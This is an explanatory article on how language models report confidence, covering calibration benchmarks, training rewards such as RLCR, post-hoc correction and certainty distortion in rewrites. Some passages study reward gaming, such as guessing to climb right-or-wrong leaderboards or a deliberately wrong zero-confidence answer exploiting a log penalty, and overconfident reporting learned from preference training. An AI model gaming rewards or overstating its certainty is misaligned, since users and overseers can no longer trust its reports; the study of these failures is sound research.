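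Anyone using a chat interface can, with a few extra words, ask a model to state its confidence in an answer as a number or phrase. This is called *verbalised confidence*. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the number is just generated text, because models learn how people express confidence, not how often their own answers are right. Calibration can also depend on the prompt, as Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

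Another approach is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. This requires only the model's text output, but ten samples cost ten times as much as one. Scale AI notes that resampling gave better calibration than stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but calls it prohibitively expensive for hard reasoning problems. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because the agreement is then mistaken for certainty.

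A *probe* is a simple formula that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct, using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question) rather than its text. To build one, researchers need access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known answers, on which they record the activations and fit the formula. Running the probe then takes very little computation, but a probe fitted to trivia may fail on law or medicine.

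### One question, two confidences

Suppose someone asks a model what year Marguerite Perey discovered the element francium. The model answers "1939" and, when asked for its confidence, gives 95%.

The user then asks ten more times, with the model set to vary its answers. It writes "1939" four times, "It was in 1939" twice, "1937" three times and "1940" once. *Semantic entropy*, a measure that Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed from 2023, first groups answers that mean the same thing. The usual test is whether each answer implies the other. Here that leaves three groups, with shares $p_c$ of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

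$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c\approx 0.90.$$

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.3 if all ten differed. Without the grouping, the two ways of writing 1939 would count as different answers and the entropy would be 1.28. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so the user needs a record of past questions to learn how often answers with an entropy of 0.90 are right. A cruder option is to use the largest group's share, 60%, as the confidence.

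A user who needs to be 80% sure before printing the date would print it if given the model's stated 95%, but look it up if given the 60% from the samples. The date is correct, so the 95% gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.16. One correct answer doesn't show that verbalised confidence is the better method, though. If the model states 95% for a hundred such answers and 60 of them are right, the samples gave the better estimate.

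### What post-training changed

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to give useful answers, often by rewarding the ones people prefer.

Pretraining encourages calibrated token probabilities. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If token $w$ follows a passage with frequency $q(w)$ and the model gives it probability $p(w)$, the average penalty is

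$$-\sum_w q(w)\ln p(w),$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. The penalty is therefore strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reward for the preferred answer has no such property. If people prefer answer B, the model earns the most by putting all of its probability on B, even when B is right only 70% of the time.

Early experiments fit this account. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4's expected calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterward. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored a post-trained model's calibration with a single adjustment that made all of its probabilities less extreme, which suggests that post-training had mostly distorted the size of the probabilities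 and left their order intact.

Those results concern token probabilities, but most users see only what a chatbot states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses probes to identify one direction in the models' activations that predicts accuracy and is well calibrated, and another that governs the confidence the models state. The cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), so a change in the internal estimate of accuracy hardly moves the stated confidence. When the researchers pushed the stated confidence towards the internal estimate, the calibration error fell substantially.

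The probe's good calibration is not very surprising, because a formula fitted to recorded outcomes tends to be calibrated on similar questions. The separation between the two directions is more informative, because it suggests that some of the overconfidence users see arises when the model puts its internal estimate into words, at the first of the five handoffs. If so, better reporting could remove that overconfidence without teaching the model new facts. The next section covers training methods that attempt this.

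### Factual questions

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard shows calibration error next to accuracy. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the key. Scale calculates a root-mean-square calibration error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin, averaging the squares and taking the root. This gives large gaps more weight than the expected calibration error does.

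When the exam first appeared, every model Scale measured was right less than 10% of the time and had a calibration error above 80 points. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures as of 1 May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 46 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44 | 38 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 41 | 50 |
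| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36 | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24 | 67 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8 | 79 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4 | 80 |

As of late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale's leaderboard was right 55% of the time and had a calibration error of 39. The runner-up was right 46.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 20, by far the lowest on the leaderboard. Scale lists no calibration error for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was right 46% of the time.

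Higher accuracy alone could explain much of the fall from 80 points. A model whose stated confidence is always 95% has an error of 90 points when it gets 5% of the questions right and 40 points when it gets 55% right. The published figures also put an upper limit on each model's average confidence. A root-mean-square error is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus the error. The limit is 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rules out almost nothing. It is about 67% for the November runner-up, so that model's average confidence must have been well below 95%, though it may still have been overconfident by as much as 20 points.

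HLE also makes models look worse calibrated than they would on ordinary questions, because it includes only questions that several leading models got wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on a set of questions and gets 80% of them right. On just the questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 80 points. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones. Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because they cause confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research group FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated the finding and now maintain a corrected version.

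In April 2025 Scale AI reported that o3 and the smaller o4-mini had much lower calibration errors on HLE than earlier models. But on the easier school maths problems of GSM8K, o3 was more underconfident than its predecessors. OpenAI's reasoning models did state lower confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, but not by the right amount. Lowering o3's stated confidence to correct for its HLE results would have made its calibration worse on school maths.

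*ConfidenceBench* (2026) keeps its 200 multiple-choice questions private so that models can't train on them, and scores stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester. One person is a weak benchmark and 200 questions in English are a narrow sample, but the result shows that models can be overconfident on HLE without being poorly calibrated everywhere. Larger models and those that reasoned longer generally did better, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

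A buyer can't infer the quality of a model's confidence from its accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) plotted language models' accuracy on several benchmarks against their discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination varied widely, and the more accurate models didn't always discriminate better.

### Declining to answer

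Some benchmarks measure whether a model answers at all, rather than the probability it states. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining scores 0. If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering scores $p-(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 50%. A model that could estimate $p$ perfectly would therefore score best by answering when $p$ is above 50% and declining when it is below.

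In a copy of the results from 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

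Carbon gave fewer correct answers than Fable but was much better at distinguishing the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On these figures, Fable is the better adviser only when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Like the hospital alarm, a model that declines to answer some questions applies the same threshold for every user, and users who see only an answer can't tell whether the model was 55% or 99% sure.

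The hallucination rate is easy to misread on its own, because a model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Calibration has a similar problem, since a forecaster can be calibrated by always stating the base rate.

Models have nonetheless improved at this within a year. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right, and Grok 4 to 64%. Their net scores were therefore near −10 and near zero, respectively. The current version of the benchmark omits questions that had become too easy, which lowers most scores, so the rise to 54 probably understates the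 progress.

Developers' *system cards*, the safety and capability reports that accompany new models, also focus on abstention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that they seldom include a calibration curve. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests for invented facts and for questions built on false premises. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and 27% incorrectly, and expressed uncertainty on the other 12.9%. It therefore expressed uncertainty on about a third of the questions it didn't answer correctly, about the same share as Fable 5.1.

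The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 uses the word "calibrated" in judging the model's scientific taste. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams of experts worked on biology and rare-earth problems with the model's help. Anthropic calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how original minor variations on existing work were. The passage includes no stated probabilities that could be scored against outcomes.

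### Future events

Forecasting tests a model on questions whose answers aren't known yet. For a quiz question about francium, the only uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, but the result of a future election would be uncertain even given everything published so far. Declining to answer doesn't help someone who has to plan for the result, and a probability of 55% may be the best forecast available.

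ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probabilities from models and people for events that haven't happened yet, so no answer can be in a model's training data. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is roughly the gap between a calibrated forecaster who always gives probabilities of 9% or 91% and one who always gives 11% or 89%. The institute extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

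The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which forecasting bots compete on new questions. Its teams of professional forecasters beat the best bots in each quarter from the summer of 2024 to the middle of 2025. Those bots and GPT-4.5 are now several generations old, so their results can't establish how well GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 forecasts, and neither can scores on factual questions.

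Some forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is already a probability. A model that can see the price may score well by repeating it. That is a sensible forecast, but a decision-maker who can also see the price learns nothing new from it.

### Long tasks

A manager who hands an AI agent a day's work needs to know beforehand how likely it is to finish. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to measure how well a model predicts this for tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The model reads the instruction, without access to the computer, and gives its probability of success five times, and the researchers average the five answers. The agent then attempts the task repeatedly, because it may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. The researchers compute *overconfidence* as the average stated probability minus the average success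 rate, and also calculate a Brier score over every attempt.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could predict its own success in research mathematics. The model selected 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and gave each a probability. The researchers removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its probabilities discriminated about as well as those of the model in the hospital example, with an AUROC of 0.714 against 0.70. That would help a mathematician decide which problems to give the model first.

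Selecting questions by the model's own probability, as was done here, doesn't make a calibrated model look overconfident, because its 60% predictions are still right 60% of the time after the questions below 50% are discarded. HLE's selection has that effect because it kept questions that models got wrong. Selecting by probability does make discrimination harder, because it removes the hopeless conjectures, which should be the easiest to recognise. The AUROC of 0.714 among problems the model had judged promising may therefore understate how well it would separate promising problems from hopeless ones.

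During a long task, an agent could also report its confidence after each step. Lin and colleagues show that calibration at every step does not make the agent calibrated about the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent is right to be 90% confident in each. If mistakes are independent, all ten steps succeed in about 35% of runs ($0.9^{10}$). If mistakes always occur together, all ten succeed in 90% of runs. If each step goes wrong in a different tenth of the runs, every run has one mistake and fails. The step confidences are perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so calculating the chance that the whole task succeeds also requires knowing how errors at different steps are related. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real runs were linked.

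In a test of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the confidence the agents stated along the way did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. For many of these runs, a supervisor could have learned as much from a step counter as from asking the agent. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run, when an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

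## How are models trained to report calibrated confidence?

Training moves a model towards whatever earns a higher score, so the model learns to report its doubts only if doing so scores better than guessing. On most benchmarks, guessing scores better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the software test SWE-bench, and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

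### Why guessing pays

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above 0. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses on those 40, getting 4 right and giving 36 false answers. The second model ranks higher on the benchmark, 64 to 60.

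Kalai and colleagues trace models' falsehoods to pretraining. A model that has never seen a person's birthday may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those token probabilities are reasonable, but the user sees only the date the model writes, with no sign that 364 others were as likely. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

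Post-training could instead teach the model to decline to answer. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's own account of the work, likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. But teaching a model to abstain usually lowers its benchmark scores.

### Putting the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model how many. The instructions would say that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. The expected score of an answer is then

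$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, a slip.) AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer, uses a threshold of 50% for everyone. If the question states the threshold, one model can serve a user who needs 50% and a user who needs 90%, and an auditor can vary the threshold and check that the errors fall as they should.

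Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed in a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, how right-or-wrong grading discourages a useful safeguard. They gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. In a second run, each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The table shows the percentage of questions in each category, with the wrong and declined shares calculated from the published scores.

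| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

With the check, GPT-5 gave users 30 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 7 fewer right ones. Most people would prefer that result, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would score all four models lower with the check than without it.

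When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score. It also raised accuracy when the prompt said errors carried no penalty, but that prompt told the models never to abstain, so the check only picked the better of two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the penalty. Declining every question would have scored higher, so stating the threshold does not by itself teach a model to judge whether it has met it.

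Real users also rarely name a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and their scheme does not allow for an answer such as "probably 1939". If a model stated its probability, readers could apply their own threshold.

### A reward for an honest number

Developers commonly train *reasoning models*, which write out their thinking before they answer, with the same binary mark: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the mark. Their model states an answer and a confidence $q$, and it receives

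$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is smallest when the model states $q=p$, as the first section showed, and it then equals $p(1-p)$. Subtracting that from the expected mark for correctness gives

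$$p-p(1-p)=p^2.$$

Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model's expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that this answer is correct.

Without the correctness term, a model could avoid the Brier penalty entirely by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reported at 60% confidence, would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Under RLCR, that answer receives an average reward of 0.36, while the deliberately wrong answer still receives 0. Not every proper scoring rule could replace the Brier score. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score better than any honestly reported answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

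Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six question sets it had not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy: HotpotQA | Accuracy: other sets | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: other sets | Brier: HotpotQA | Brier: other sets | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: other sets |
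|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

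The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gets the same scores as if it claimed 100% confidence every time. It is wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its Brier score and calibration error are both 0.37. Its AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance.

RLCR removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Its Brier score was 0.21, but stating 62% for every question would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement in that score came from no longer claiming certainty. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

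The training reward improved calibration more than the instructions did. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. RLCR's main limitation is that somebody must be able to mark the answers, which is easy for trivia and mathematics and much harder for a legal opinion or a strategy memo.

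### Correcting the number afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and correct its confidence later. *Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017, divides the scores $z_i$ behind the model's probabilities by a constant $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developer chooses $T$ on questions with known answers. A value above 1 makes every probability less extreme. With two possible answers and $T=2$, odds of 99:1 become about 10:1, so 99% turns into 91%. *Platt scaling* is similar but fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable constants. Both need little computation, and neither changes which of two answers the model ranks higher. Neither can help much with a model that always reports 100%, because any correction must give every answer the same new number.

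The third row of the table shows a more ambitious correction, in which Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to read each question and answer and predict whether the answer was right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, so a developer who cares most about that ability might prefer it. But it requires training and running two large models, and its advantage in the mathematics experiment disappeared on unfamiliar questions.

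These methods correct the confidence score for a single answer. A page of prose may contain twenty claims, some with percentages, some with a "probably" and most with neither, so it has no single score to rescale.

### Hedges that match the model's own answers

*Faithful Uncertainty Tuning* works on the words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, start from the observation that a model may give different answers when someone repeats a question, yet sound certain each time. They build training examples from the model's own answers:

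1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, count how many of the other nine do not contradict it.
3. Pick a phrase to match that share, using a table based on research into how people interpret such phrases. "Likely" covers 55% to 70%, for instance.
4. Have another model work the phrase into the answer, and train the original model on the result.

Of the ten earlier answers about francium, six were 1939, three were 1937 and one was 1940. Each 1939 answer matches five of the other nine, or 56%, so its training example reads "It is likely that Perey discovered francium in 1939". The 1937 answers get "unlikely", and the 1940 answer gets "impossible".

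The method doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so it is far easier to apply than RLCR. Eikema and colleagues evaluated it by comparing how certain each answer sounded with how consistently the model gave it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, and the training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points.

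The answers can be strange to read. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. Elsley was the model's low-confidence best guess, but the person asking would probably take the reply as a denial. On the main test set, more than half of the answers came with "impossible" or "almost impossible". Numbers might be less confusing, and a version that predicted numerical confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.81.

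Faithfulness is also a weaker property than calibration. If a model has learned the wrong date and repeats it ten times, this training will teach it to state that date with certainty. Eikema and colleagues accept this. They want hedges to reflect the uncertainty a model already has, and they leave correcting its answers to other training. This fits the previous section's finding that a model's internal estimate of its accuracy can be much better than the confidence it states.

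### Rewarding the reader's forecast

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the forecasts people make after reading a model's text, whereas the methods described so far evaluate the text itself. It defines a model as *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if those forecasts are calibrated. The text may use percentages, hedges or several competing claims, as long as the reader ends up with calibrated probabilities.

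Researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 7B in two stages. First they sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had Anthropic's Claude 2 merge them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs credited a song to one band and 5% to another, the summary would name both bands with those levels of confidence. Training on these summaries taught Llama to state its confidence in the same way.

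In the second stage the model wrote a paragraph without seeing the question that would follow. Another program, standing in for the reader, used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. For example, suppose a paragraph leads the reader to put 95% on one of two answers, and such paragraphs are right 60% of the time. The average reward is

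$$0.6\ln 0.95+0.4\ln 0.05\approx-1.23.$$

A paragraph that led the reader to 60% would receive a reward of about −0.67, so the model does better by stating the claim less confidently. Although a logarithmic reward would fail in RLCR, it is safe here because it depends on the probability the reader assigns to the true answer, which the model can't raise by writing nonsense and expressing no confidence in it.

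Band and colleagues compared the calibrated model with a version of Llama that they had trained purely for factual accuracy. Readers of the calibrated model's output made forecasts that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers, although training had used only simulated ones. Simulated readers also did better on science questions unlike those used in training, and the model wrote reasonably calibrated biographies, a task it had not been trained on. Its calibration error was comparable to that of the much more knowledgeable GPT-4.

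Some of the calibrated model's accuracy in the biographies came from making more claims that were true but imprecise, which count as correct but tell the reader less. The readers were also told to ignore anything they already knew. A doctor reading a note about her own patient will not ignore what she knows, so text that produces calibrated forecasts in an uninformed reader may mislead her in the way that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe.

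### What annotators prefer and what developers ask for

For most of what people ask a chatbot, nobody has an answer key. Developers instead show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The usual formula gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose annotators choose the unhedged version of an otherwise identical answer 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the unhedged version $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$ higher, so the chatbot receives that much less reward whenever it hedges, even when the hedge is right.

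Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined preference data in 2024 and found that annotators were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In 2025, Leng and colleagues reported that reward models favoured responses with high stated confidence whether or not the responses were good. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states outright that training on human feedback rewards confident responses regardless of correctness.

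A bias against hedges is sometimes justified, since a needless "possibly" makes an answer worse. Leng's result concerns confidence that the response did not deserve, so it is the more damaging one. However, Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that models trained on human feedback state confidences that are better calibrated than their token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues credit the same kind of training with reducing some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. Preference training may therefore make a model more truthful overall while teaching it to sound too confident when it is wrong.

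The developers' own rules call for the opposite. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated in its uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This covers both calibration and faithfulness, as defined above. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version of OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify by how much.

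The missing amount determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses 0.01 points, the model should answer whenever it has at least about a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, it should answer only when it is at least 99% sure. Both penalties are consistent with OpenAI's ranking, so annotators and engineers have to choose the amount. A benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong sets the penalty to zero.

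### A system that only estimates

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues go beyond adjusting chatbots' rewards and propose *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions using those theories.

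Scientist AI would average the predictions of competing theories, weighted by how probable each theory is, instead of relying only on the most probable one. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance to a theory on which a new chemical process has a 1% risk of exploding, and a 30% chance to a rival on which the risk is 40%. The combined risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was below a threshold.

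The separation between estimating and acting is easy to undo. Anyone could write a program that repeatedly uses the system to estimate which of a thousand possible steps is most likely to achieve some goal, then carries out that step. The result is an agent, even though the system inside it only answers questions. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents, because customers who want work done will pay for them. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly addresses this, since companies can still sell agents, but somebody must then require them to use it.

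No computer can list every theory that fits the data, so a real system would have to approximate the average, and if it left out the true theory it could be confidently wrong. Its probabilities would also be hard to check where checking matters most, because testing a threshold of one in a million against outcomes requires millions of comparable cases. Developers could measure calibration on common, minor harms, but they would have to assume that it also held for catastrophes.

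## What happens to stated uncertainty when a language model summarises or rewrites a text?

People often ask language models to summarise research papers, put medical reports into plain language and polish their own drafts. The new version can sound more or less certain than the original even if every fact in it is the same. A model repeatedly paraphrased a sentence from a radiology report that there "could be" tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). The wording changed to "may be present" and then to "are present", though nobody had looked at the scan again.

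The example comes from Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who call such a change *certainty distortion*. The term covers any change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning, regardless of whether the claim is true. Toning down an overconfident source therefore counts as distortion, even though it may leave readers better calibrated.

### Measuring a change in certainty

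If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change from an original $x_o$ to a rewrite $x_M$ is

$$\delta=c(x_M)-c(x_o).$$

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ is not zero. The difficulty is in finding $c$. Older classifiers score one sentence at a time, and they give almost every confident sentence the same high score. One of them gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" a conclusion and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore estimate the change directly, by comparing the two texts:

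1. They show both texts to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which is the original.
2. The model picks the text that presents its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B" with "no clear difference" in the middle.
3. They repeat the comparison with the order of the texts reversed.
4. If the two answers agree on the direction, they keep the weaker one. If the answers point in opposite directions, they record a tie.

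To check this judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs of scientific sentences on the same scale. The annotators agreed only weakly (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so there was no firm set of correct answers. The researchers instead measured how well each person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's. The rank correlation was 0.34 for a typical annotator and 0.47 for GPT-5.4 mini. The judge therefore meets the modest standard of being a better guide to how people in general read a sentence than one randomly chosen person would be.

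An earlier test, with a preliminary version of the prompt, gives some idea of the judge's errors. The researchers had other models edit scientific findings to raise, lower or preserve their certainty. The judge detected 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. It also reported a shift in 13 of the 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, including 9 increases. A measured distortion rate near 13% could therefore be mostly noise, as could a small part of any tilt towards certainty.

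### Single sentences

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the radiology sentences were drawn from those a classifier had labelled uncertain, so hedges were more common than in ordinary reports. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. The table shows how often the models changed the certainty of the original.

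| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Many of these changes are small. A change from "suggest" to "indicate" counts as much towards the rate as a change from "may" to "is". When Belem and colleagues counted only the rewrites that the judge called *clearly* more or less certain, the rates for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. These stricter figures are probably more relevant to most decisions. A reader who acts on any claim that seems more than 50% likely would make the same decision whether it sounded 80% or 85% likely.

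Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions on the scientific findings were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, which raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, but Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. Llama's radiology result is less certain than the overall pattern, because an older classifier, trained on people's ratings of certainty, found about ten times as many upward as downward shifts in the same paraphrases. However, that classifier matches the annotators less well than GPT-5.4 mini does.

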